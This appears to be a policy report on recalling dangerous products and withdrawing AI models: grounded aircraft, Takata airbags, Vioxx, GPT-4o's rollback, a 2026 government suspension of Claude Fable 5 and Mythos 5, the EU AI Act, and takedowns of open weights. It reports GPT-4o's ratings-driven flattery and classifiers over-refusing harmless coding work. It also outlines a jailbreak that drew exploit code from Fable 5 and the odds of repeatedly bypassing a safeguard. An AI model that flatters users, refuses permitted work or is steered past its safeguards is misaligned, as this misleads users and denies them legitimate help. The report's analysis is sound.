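The A320 order was the easiest to give because airlines already had an earlier version of the software that worked. Regulators could demand an immediate repair without grounding the fleet for long. The 737 MAX had no earlier version to restore, since MCAS had been part of the aircraft from the start, so the fleet had to stay grounded until Boeing finished a new design. Regulators probably find it easier to act early when a safe earlier version exists. If so, an AI developer that keeps its previous model ready to restore can repair a failure quickly and also removes one of the main reasons to hesitate before acting.

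In both the 737 MAX and Davis-Besse delays, the regulator already suspected a serious fault and had a formal estimate of the risk, and the company had offered to deal with the problem within a few months. Stopping at once would certainly have been expensive, while the estimate made the danger of waiting look small. Both estimates turned out to depend on poor information. A stronger legal power would probably not have helped, since the FAA could already have grounded the aircraft, and the NRC could have shut down the reactor, the same day.

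GAO recommended that the NRC write specific guidance on when to shut a plant down. The NRC disagreed because it thought its existing guidance was sufficient. Written criteria would have made it harder for the NRC to apply a standard meant for something else and then accept a risk that exceeded it, though they would not have revealed the cavity at Davis-Besse.

Timing also affects how useful a recall is. In the invented example, publishing a model at once was better only if a recall kept the loss from a harmful release below 20. If a company could switch off its model in 35 seconds but took five months to decide to, the loss might well exceed 20.

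## Why product recalls recover only part of what was sold

US law requires carmakers to repair recalled cars for free, but it doesn't require owners to bring them in. A driver can legally keep using a car whose airbag may explode, while an airline that ignores a grounding order can lose its licence. About a third of recalled cars are still unrepaired more than a year after the recall begins.

### How a US car recall works

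The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees recalls of cars and car equipment. A recall starts when the manufacturer or the agency finds a defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk, or a vehicle that breaks a federal safety standard. A manufacturer that discovers a defect has five working days to report it. If the company won't act, the Secretary of Transportation can decide that the defect exists and order a recall.

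According to NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025), a manufacturer must write to every owner by first-class post within 60 days of reporting the problem to NHTSA. If the repair isn't ready by then, the manufacturer must still send the letter, then send another once parts are available. It must also tell NHTSA how many vehicles it has repaired, every quarter for two years and then once a year for three more.

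NHTSA can order a manufacturer to send more letters, but it cannot make owners get their cars repaired. Dealers may not sell a new car with an unrepaired defect, and rental companies may not rent out a car with one. Used-car dealers may sell such cars, and people have died from defects in recalled cars bought from them.

### How many cars get the repair

NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026), a report to Congress, gives an average completion rate of 65.8% for recalls begun between 2012 and 2022. Large recalls count for more in this average than small ones.

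NHTSA's official repair rate is somewhat higher than the share of recalled vehicles that get repaired. NHTSA divides the number of vehicles repaired by the number recalled, after subtracting those that were exported, scrapped, stolen, or out of reach for some other legitimate reason. If a recall covers 100 cars, 30 of them fall into these groups, and dealers repair 50, the official rate is 71%, although only half the cars were repaired. Subtracting scrapped cars is fair because they can't hurt anyone, but exported cars still can. NHTSA also has no way to check the counts that manufacturers send it.

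Vehicle age affects recall completion more than any other factor NHTSA has measured. Cars up to three years old have the highest completion rate, at around 87%. For recalls between 2014 and 2018, NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates Report* (2021) found a rate of 62% when the oldest vehicle was four to nine years old, and 45% when it was ten or more. When Toyota recalled its 2013 Camry in the year it was built, 88% of owners had the repair done, compared with 37% for a recall of the 2003 Camry in the same year.

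In NHTSA's statistical model, each extra year of age cuts the odds of repair by an estimated 23%. The odds are the number of repaired cars for every unrepaired one, so a recall that repairs 80% of cars has odds of 4 to 1. If the same cars were five years older, the odds would be 4 × 0.77⁵, or about 1.1 to 1, and 52% would be repaired. If they were ten years older, 23% of them would be repaired. The model can't separate the effect of a car's age from the effects of other things that change with it, such as who owns the car and whether it is still under warranty.

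### Why owners don't come

The dealer who sold a new car knows the buyer and sees the car again for servicing, but after a resale or two, the manufacturer may not know who has it. In older recalls, up to 30% of the unrepaired cars change owner or address in a year. One manufacturer found that about 45% of the owners it was still trying to reach might not be getting its letters. Another project sent people to knock on doors and found that nearly half of the registration details were wrong.

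Owners who receive a recall letter may ignore it. In a 2018 survey, 40% gave inconvenience as their main reason for not having the repair done. Some people thought the letter was a scam or a sales pitch. Others thought the airbag might only fail to inflate, when it could spray metal at them.

Owners are also less likely to get a recall repair when the manufacturer takes longer to provide it. NHTSA found completion rates of about 80% when the repair was available within 60 days and about 50% when it took more than a year. GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2024) reports that rental companies and a consumer group complained about delays in getting parts.

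No annual check catches cars that have missed their recall repairs. Independent garages see about 90% of vehicles regularly, but they have no duty to look for open recalls, and many don't have the time. Four states have used federal grants to tell owners about open recalls when they renew their registration or have the car inspected. They sent notices about 9.5 million open recalls, and owners had nearly two million of the repairs done during the programmes. That is a good result for a reminder, but about four in five of the repairs were still not done.

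Some governments use car registration to enforce recalls. Germany withdraws a car's registration if the owner keeps ignoring a recall. Australia and Japan temporarily refused to register cars with unrepaired Takata airbags, and Australia's completion rate for that recall reached 99.9%, so the low American rate is not inevitable. NHTSA objects that a registration ban would fall hardest on poorer households, who tend to own the older cars and may have no other way to get to work. That harm is real, though the same households also face most of the danger from the unrepaired cars.

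### Takata airbags

An airbag inflator is a small metal canister of propellant that fires in a crash. Takata, a Japanese supplier, used a propellant that heat and humidity can break down over the years. A degraded inflator can burst and throw metal fragments into the car, even in a minor collision. In a *Consumer Alert* of February 2026, NHTSA put the toll in the United States at 28 people killed and at least 400 reportedly injured.

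The Takata airbag recall is the largest auto recall in US history, covering about 67 million airbags from 19 manufacturers. By January 2021 the manufacturers had repaired or otherwise accounted for about 50 million of them, according to NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2021). Three years later GAO put completion at almost 80%. Carfax estimated that more than five million vehicles still had the defective airbags in February 2026, according to Digital Dealer's *CARFAX* (2026). By then Fiat Chrysler had replaced 6.6 million inflators, and it told the owners of its last 225,000 unrepaired vehicles to stop driving them.

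Getting this far took much more than the usual letter. NHTSA ordered the manufacturers into a joint programme, overseen by an independent monitor, that supplied scarce parts first to the oldest cars in the hottest places. Manufacturers contacted owners at least monthly, in several languages, and some sent mechanics to people's homes. Letters from state motor-vehicle departments led to two to three times as many repairs as the manufacturers' letters alone, probably because people trusted them more.

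The cars left unrepaired also tend to be more dangerous, because older inflators are more likely to explode and older cars are less likely to be repaired. A recall that fixes 80% of the airbags has therefore probably removed less than 80% of the danger.

Carmakers are still adding vehicles to the Takata airbag recalls. In November 2026 Honda and Toyota recalled another 1.6 million, according to Claims Journal's *Honda, Toyota Recalling 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Rupture Risk* (2026). The inflators in these vehicles contain a drying agent, which was missing from all the inflators that had killed people. None of the newly recalled inflators had ruptured, but long-term monitoring had found signs that the propellant might be degrading. Honda's part of the recall covers 2012 and 2013 models, so even this early warning came when the cars were more than a decade old and many had presumably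 changed hands.

On 1 December 2026 Eric Green, the trustee of a fund that compensates Takata's victims, asked officials in 56 US states and territories to require the recall repair before a vehicle can be re-registered, pass inspection or change owners. EconoTimes' *Takata Fund Trustee Urges States To Require Recall Completion* identified no state or territory that had adopted the requirement.

### Household goods

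Among privately owned products, recalls work best for cars, because cars are registered, they cost enough to be worth repairing, and dealers everywhere can do the work. NHTSA also oversees recalls of child seats, tyres and other equipment, which are less successful because the owners are harder to reach.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which oversees American recalls of household goods, reported at a 2017 workshop that companies had corrected about 65% of all recalled units, but only about 6% of the units that consumers had already bought. Companies can easily remove products from warehouses and shops but rarely get them back from people's homes. The 6% figure makes the remaining danger look somewhat greater than it is, because many people presumably throw away a faulty $20 heater without claiming the refund, and nobody counts them.

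### Vioxx

Medicines are easier to withdraw because patients use them up. Once pharmacies stop selling a drug, most people run out within weeks, even if no tablets are recovered. Merck began selling Vioxx, a painkiller used mainly for arthritis, in 1999 and withdrew it worldwide on 30 September 2004. A trial of about 2,600 people had found that those taking Vioxx had heart attacks, strokes and similar events at roughly twice the rate of those taking a placebo. The difference emerged only after 18 months of use.

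By then more than 80 million people had taken the drug, the cardiologist Eric Topol wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that year. David Graham of the US Food and Drug Administration and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious coronary heart disease in the United States. The estimate is rough because they applied the extra risk seen in trials to the number of Americans taking the drug. Even the low end is thousands of times the number of Americans killed by Takata airbags, although not all of the people with heart disease died.

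An early warning came from a trial published in 2000, in which heart attacks were about four times as common among patients on Vioxx as among those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart rather than Vioxx harming it. This was possible, since the trial had no placebo group, but Vioxx stayed on sale for almost four more years.

The harm from Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller, was hard to detect from ordinary use. Doctors notice when a drug causes a rare and strange disease, but heart attacks are common in the age group that takes arthritis drugs, so a doctor who saw one more had no particular reason to blame a painkiller. Millions of people used Vioxx for years, and it still took controlled trials to show that it increased the risk of heart attacks. The withdrawal worked about as well as any withdrawal can, but it did nothing for people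 who had already had heart attacks.

### Recalls that come to the owner

Some car recalls no longer require a visit to a dealer, because the manufacturer can send new software over a wireless connection. NHTSA officials told GAO that these recalls have very high completion rates, since the owner has so little to do. They were a small but growing share of recalls in 2024.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly every one it had sold in the United States, because its Autopilot driver-assistance system did too little to keep drivers paying attention. It sent the repair as a software update, so it didn't need anyone's address and could reach second and third owners as easily as the first. An ordinary recall of that size would have required two million letters and two million trips to a garage. The A320 software rollback was also quick, but someone still had to load the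 old version onto each aircraft.

In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Tesla's update worked, partly because cars that already had it had gone on crashing. Tesla had also said that owners had to opt in to part of the change and could easily reverse it. So a manufacturer can update nearly every car and still leave some of the danger in place, if the fix is weak or drivers decline or reverse it.

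A connection also helps with mechanical faults, though less. Some new cars show recall notices on the dashboard screen. In a typical system, the notice returns every seven days until the driver dismisses it, then starts again if the car is still unrepaired after 90 days. These notices can reach owners whose address the manufacturer has lost, but the owner still has to spend an afternoon getting the car repaired.

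### What a partial recall is worth

A recall reduces harm roughly in proportion to the number of units that the maker can find and whose owners agree to the repair. In the invented AI release from the section on proof, publishing at once was the better choice only if a recall cut the loss from 60 to below 20. If harm falls in proportion to the number of units repaired, the average American car recall, at 65.8%, would leave a loss of about 20.5, just above that threshold. A household-goods recall, at 6%, would leave about 56, which is hardly better than no recall. Both estimates favor the recall, because they assume that no harm happens before it starts and that the repaired units are as dangerous as the missed ones. They also assume that owners don't object to the repair, but some people who hold a model's weights will not want one.

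## How AI models served by their developers have been withdrawn

A change to a hosted model reaches every user at once, whereas a car recall depends on owners who may ignore the notice. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off its two newest models worldwide within five hours of receiving a letter from the US government. In 2025 OpenAI took about a day to replace the faulty version of GPT-4o after deciding to. Deciding when to act was harder than making the change, and so was doing without the model afterwards.

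### From limits on users to full shutdown

A developer can do a great deal short of switching a model off. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, sorted the options into five groups:

| Measure | What the developer does | What most users notice |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Blocks particular people, or admits only approved ones | Nothing, unless they lose access |
| Limits on frequency | Caps the number of requests, users or connected applications | Waiting |
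| Limits on abilities | Filters outputs, shortens the text the model can take in at once, or stops it from setting its own sub-goals | More refusals and weaker results |
| Limits on uses | Bans high-stakes applications, or cuts the model off from tools such as a web browser | Some products stop working |
| Shutdown | Takes the model off the market, cuts power to its servers, deletes it, or bars its return until an independent review | Everything built on the model stops |

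Developers can combine these measures. In one imagined case, a company lets customers send more requests per hour, and people use the extra capacity to run unsupervised AI agents. Journalists discover that someone is using the agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers on an approved list, such as emergency services. This works only if the company drew up the list before the emergency.

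O'Brien and colleagues want developers to do much of the work before any incident. Developers would decide what will trigger a restriction and who can order it, write the right to restrict access into customers' contracts, and prepare fallback systems. These recommendations cover only models whose developers still control access.

A permanent release by one company can also force another to withdraw its model. In a second imagined case, attackers use a leaked model to write prompts that defeat a hosted model's filters faster than the host can repair them. The host has to remove its model from the market, although nobody has stolen its weights.

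Early withdrawals were easy because hardly anyone depended on the models. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016 because it posted abusive messages, and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days in 2022 because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues feared that companies would hesitate more once other businesses had built products on a model, especially if less careful competitors were ready to take those customers.

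### GPT-4o's flattery, and the people who missed GPT-4o

OpenAI released its flawed GPT-4o update on 24 and 25 April 2025. By its own account, it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. People tend to like being agreed with, and OpenAI later concluded that the new signal had weakened the one that kept flattery in check. Before the launch, a few expert testers had felt that the model seemed slightly off. But the model did well on the standard tests, a trial group of users liked it, and OpenAI had no test for flattery, so it released the update.

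By Sunday 27 April, two days after the release was complete, OpenAI had recognised the problem. That night it reduced the flattery by changing the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Detection and reversal together took about four days.

The fault was unusually easy to spot because users were posting examples of the model's absurd praise online. A model that gave slightly worse medical advice to a small group of people would be more like Vioxx, whose harm nobody could see in any single patient. OpenAI could have rolled back that model just as quickly, but it might have taken months to find the fault.

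When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but so many users complained that it restored the model for paying subscribers within days. Some had come to regard GPT-4o as a friend, and others preferred its writing. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, when by its count only 0.1% of users chose it each day. That was still probably hundreds of thousands of people, and some of them petitioned and protested again.

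The warmth these users missed was close to the fault that OpenAI had corrected in April 2025. Because OpenAI hosted the model, they could only complain, and their complaints worked the first time because they were paying customers.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and refused most requests that could help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, its scheme for giving defenders a head start.

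Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the finding to the Treasury Secretary, and a government order followed about a day later, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026).

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

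The software developer Simon Willison measured how long the suspension took to take effect by running a script that sent Fable 5 the word "hi" about once a minute. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) puts the first failure at 9:59 p.m., four hours and 38 minutes after the government's letter arrived. The error message recommended Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model that the order did not affect.

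The government had formally imposed a limit on users, the first group in O'Brien and colleagues' list. It became a shutdown because Anthropic had no list of verified users who could keep their access. The Commerce Department in effect created one on 26 June, when it let certain trusted partners, including their foreign staff, use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies got access this way. Everyone else still had neither Mythos 5 nor Fable 5. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls entirely, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

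### The disputed jailbreak

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's account, which comes mainly from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. In that account, a partner that both sides trusted had demonstrated a jailbreak that, in Sacks's words, enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Officials asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort when Anthropic refused.

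Anthropic replied the same night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), complaining that the letter gave no details and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The model had found a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic thought that if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no leading developer could release anything.

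Over the next two weeks, Anthropic examined the Amazon report with the government and Amazon, and it published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's prompts had led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

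Anthropic was testing its own product while trying to get it back on sale. But it named the rival models, so anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, also asked the administration to lift the restrictions, according to the Miami Herald.

The government still had a reason to worry. When Anthropic first presented a Mythos model, it argued that the model was too dangerous to release broadly. Fable 5 had the same abilities behind its safeguards, so a way past them might have been the first sign of something worse. Anthropic distinguishes a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks one behaviour, from a universal one, which unlocks a whole class of behaviours. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, though the company expected someone eventually would.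 An official could not easily tell from a day-old report which kind of jailbreak it described.

In the invented example from the section on proof, holding a model back was worthwhile whenever the chance of harm exceeded one in 30. A single credible report might meet that low threshold and justify suspending a hosted model, but the calculation assumes that the suspension prevents the harm. If attackers could get the same help from GPT-5.5 that evening, the suspension prevented almost nothing, and even certainty about the jailbreak would not have justified it.

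Later evidence mostly favours Anthropic. The company reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and named the same centre as the office that does such evaluations, according to S&P Global (2026). Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised the matter. The government has not published the results of any evaluation it may have finished before 12 June.

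Some observers suspected that the technical case was a pretext. In February President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company sought to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes people who saw the June order as further punishment and others who thought Anthropic had invited it by describing its products as dangerous. Rasser argues that, whatever the motive, even a sound technical case needs a proper process.

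### What it took to bring the models back

Anthropic's fix was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look harmful. It blocks the technique from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8.

A safeguard that blocks 99% of attempts can still fail against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic expects the few answers that get through to lack the detail an attacker needs. It also keeps Fable 5 data for 30 days to spot and stop people who probe the safeguards.

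The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, so the restored model is slightly less useful than the one that was withdrawn. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to refuse many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin, and users had complained about this before the order.

On the day the controls ended, Anthropic made several promises to the government:

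- Before releasing models that advance abilities relevant to national security, it will let officials test both the models and their safeguards.
- It will tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the repairs for testing.
- It will give staff and computing power to joint security research.
- It will work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

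It is unclear how far these were conditions for lifting the order. Lutnick's letter, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), says only that a licence is no longer required. He wrote on X that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

Anthropic is also drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a jailbreak by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. The first criterion applies the marginal risk test to a flaw instead of a release. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would have scored low on it. The government might have disagreed, but both sides would have been arguing about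 the same question.

### Who paid for the suspension

Anthropic's customers lost access to the models in the middle of their work. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5 and sued the government on 23 June. According to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable*, the company claimed that each day of the order disrupted its product and operations. Fable 5 had been public for only three days before the order, so the company had come to depend on it quickly.

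Access to Opus 4.8 reduced the loss, but switching to it took work. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's advice to clients, told companies to find every internal tool that called the suspended models, including tools that switch to the newest model automatically. Companies also had to check whether their policies and promises to customers allowed the substitute. Security teams that had been using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems lost it for two weeks. CEPA, an American think tank, concluded that an order meant to stop cyberattacks had hurt the people who defend against them.

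The suspension also made hosted models look less dependable. Sakana, a Japanese AI company, advertised its Fugu Ultra model as having advanced abilities "without the risk of export controls". According to Lawfare, the American defence contractor Palantir urged customers to use open-weight models so that they could control their own fate. If a government uses its power over hosted models too freely, it may therefore push customers towards models that no government can switch off.

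Anthropic warns investors in the prospectus for its public share offering that similar orders could come again and could damage its reputation whatever the outcome, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

### The June order compared with a grounding

The closest aviation equivalent is the FAA's March 2019 emergency order grounding the Boeing 737 MAX, which also took a product out of use before anyone had established what was wrong with it.

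| | Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence the law asks for | An air safety emergency that requires immediate action | An unacceptable risk that the item will reach foreign military intelligence |
| Evidence the government had | Two crashes with similar flight tracks | At least one report of a jailbreak, whose importance the developer disputed |
| Reasons | The FAA published its order | The department wrote privately to the company, and Bloomberg published the letter four days later |
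| Conditions for return | None at first; a published list in 2020 | None published |
| Appeal | Operators could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days | A customer sued and dropped the case once access returned |
| Substitutes | Other aircraft, where airlines had them | Older Claude models and rivals' models, immediately |
| Length | 20 months | 18 days |

The FAA also acted on suspicion, but two fatal crashes were much stronger evidence. Nobody has reported any harm from the Fable 5 jailbreak. In the Commerce Department's defense, a regulator that waits for a disaster before stopping a hosted model loses much of the benefit of being able to stop it. The FAA waited a long time after the first crash, and a second one followed.

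The two orders differ more in their legal basis. The FAA used a power that Congress created for grounding aircraft. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department had earlier used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. One of the letter's two legal grounds concerns military intelligence in a limited set of countries, including China and Russia, yet the order covered every foreigner, including British and Japanese users. The other allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

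Using an AI model over the internet may not be an export at all. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users receive answers but never the model's weights or code. The department could reply that with enough answers, a user can train a copy of the model by distillation. No court decided the question, because Legion dropped its suit.

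Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask for the kind of information an airline would normally have about a grounding. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) reproduces their questions. They requested the technical evaluations behind the order. They also asked whether other public models had the same ability, what would end the restriction and who would decide. Kessler later confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, did not have to approve the letter that imposed the restriction.

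Users of Fable 5 were clearly better off than airlines only in their substitutes. The previous model was still running, and most users could switch to it within minutes. As with the A320's old software, this probably made the order easier to give.

### Laws written for withdrawing a model

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model with the help of independent experts and access to the model itself, including source code. Article 93 lets it ask the provider for changes, and Article 101 lets it impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion, according to *How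 Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026).

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request, where necessary and appropriate, that a provider restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a risk that could affect the whole EU, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. The Commission cannot shut a model down itself, so it relies on the threat of a fine.

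The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, the products that companies build around models. ChatGPT is a system, and GPT-4o is a model inside it. Article 93 uses both words for models without defining them. The obvious reading is that the same definitions apply. The lack of a definition hardly matters for a hosted model, because turning off access is both a withdrawal and a recall, but it matters a good deal for weights that other people already hold.

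Under Article 93, the Commission can ask for measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it. The clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall does not itself require such an evaluation, only that the request meet the general condition of being necessary and appropriate. The article also sets no timetable, so a provider could face a long dialogue or a sudden request, depending on how the Commission chooses to work.

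The European Commission seems not to have used the withdrawal power yet. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, it says it prefers technical discussions with providers and keeps its formal powers for cases where those discussions fail. Christoph doubts that it has enough staff to do much more, since the unit that oversees the riskiest models is small. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

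American legislators responded to the June episode with their own proposals. On 23 July 2026 Ted Lieu, one of the four who had written to Lutnick, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system able to cause catastrophic harm. The power to order a slowdown would give officials a milder option than the June order.

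Rasser would go further and match the remedy to the finding. A narrow jailbreak would call for a repair and monitoring, while moderate help to criminals would call for narrower access and better logging. Officials could order temporary restrictions if people could get past the safeguards on a highly dangerous ability. Only an acute threat would justify an emergency order, after a review of at most 72 hours. The order would lapse unless the government proved its case to an independent evaluator and published a written finding within 30 days.

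Anthropic's models came back after 18 days, so the 30-day limit would not have shortened the suspension. Under the earlier steps, Fable 5 could have stayed online while Anthropic trained its new classifier, if an evaluator had agreed with the company that the jailbreak was narrow.

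## What remains of control after model weights are published

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 because it controlled every copy. The developer of an open-weight model controls only its own copies, so after publication both the developer and regulators have to work through the sites that share the files, the companies that host models and the businesses that build products on them. Together, these intermediaries can stop much ordinary use, but they can't stop people from using copies saved on their home computers.

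### How quickly deleted models come back

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later someone posted a BitTorrent link to the files on the message board 4chan. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that users soon put copies on Hugging Face and GitHub. Meta demanded that the sites remove them. GitHub applied one notice from Meta (2023), dated 20 March, to a network of 403 linked projects. That takedown was unusually effective, but it couldn't remove the files from BitTorrent, where they had been available for over two weeks.

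In June 2023, US Senators Hawley and Blumenthal complained that Meta seemed to have done little to vet applicants for its Llama model (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). A month later, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published the language model WizardLM-2, then deleted it a few hours later because they had forgotten to test it for toxic output. Several people had already downloaded it and put it back on GitHub and Hugging Face, as 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports. OctoAI, a company that ran models for customers, had also started hosting it and kept it available after Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI published a version of the missing test in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, but by then the release could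 no longer be undone.

Runway, the company that made the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, deleted it from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, almost two years after its release. Researchers had found child sexual abuse images in its training data, and criminals were using the model to make more. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reported more than six million downloads in the month before the deletion. Civitai, another site for sharing models, continued to offer it and hundreds of models derived from it. By 7 September, a community copy was on Hugging Face. Another copy there, Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, includes a file identical to Runway's original.

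This takedown failed partly because nobody tried to enforce it. Runway described the deletion as a "planned deprecation" of old research models, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Hugging Face said only that it had not removed the model itself. Yet a site can automatically recognise exact copies of a file by its digital fingerprint, though it would miss altered copies because any change to the contents changes the fingerprint. By November 2025 Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* page showed 2.36 million downloads for the community copy, well below the original's monthly figure. The arrival of better image generators probably explains more of that fall than the takedown does.

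By early November 2025, Google had removed Gemma, its family of open-weight models, from AI Studio, a website where developers try out its models, but it hadn't tried to withdraw the weights. Gemma had invented a criminal allegation against Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee. Google said that it had never meant Gemma for consumers, according to VentureBeat's *Developers beware Google’s Gemma model controversy exposes model lifecycle*. In a letter to Google's chief executive, Blackburn (2025) correctly objected that the removal did nothing to stop the hundreds of applications into which developers had already built the weights. She also demanded that Google shut its models down until it could control them, but Google could shut down only the models it hosts.

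People now save copies of models before a takedown. In May 2025 Civitai, under pressure from payment companies, announced a ban on models that imitate real people and gave uploaders a short time before it removed the models. Users organised an archive. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* then found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face.

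Some sites routinely share copies of open models so that they stay available if the originals are removed. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* offers open models through BitTorrent links that "can never be taken down". That is an exaggeration, because a file is no longer available through BitTorrent once nobody is sharing it. To reduce this risk, LibreAGI, a members-only archive, gives members four times the usual credit for sharing a model that only one person holds. PyTorchKR's *LibreAGI* (2026) reports that the archive's catalogue had 33 entries on 30 November 2026, totalling about 936 gigabytes, which would fit on one ordinary hard drive. The originals were all still on Hugging Face the next day, so the members were preparing for takedowns that had not happened.

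Most people still look for models on Hugging Face, so restricting access there is the most effective way to keep a model from casual users. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on, agreed in September 2026 to buy the site for $12.9 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) counted more than three million models on the site and promised to keep it open to every developer. The site's size makes it hard to police, and Casper and colleagues note that sites like this struggle to find even the models that break their own rules.

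### Licences, bans and lawsuits

A licence restrains people who can be identified and have something to lose. A bank will probably follow the terms, but a criminal won't. Meta's ban on military use did not prevent the alleged Chinese military use of its models, and Özcan and colleagues conclude that a model's availability matters more than its legal terms.

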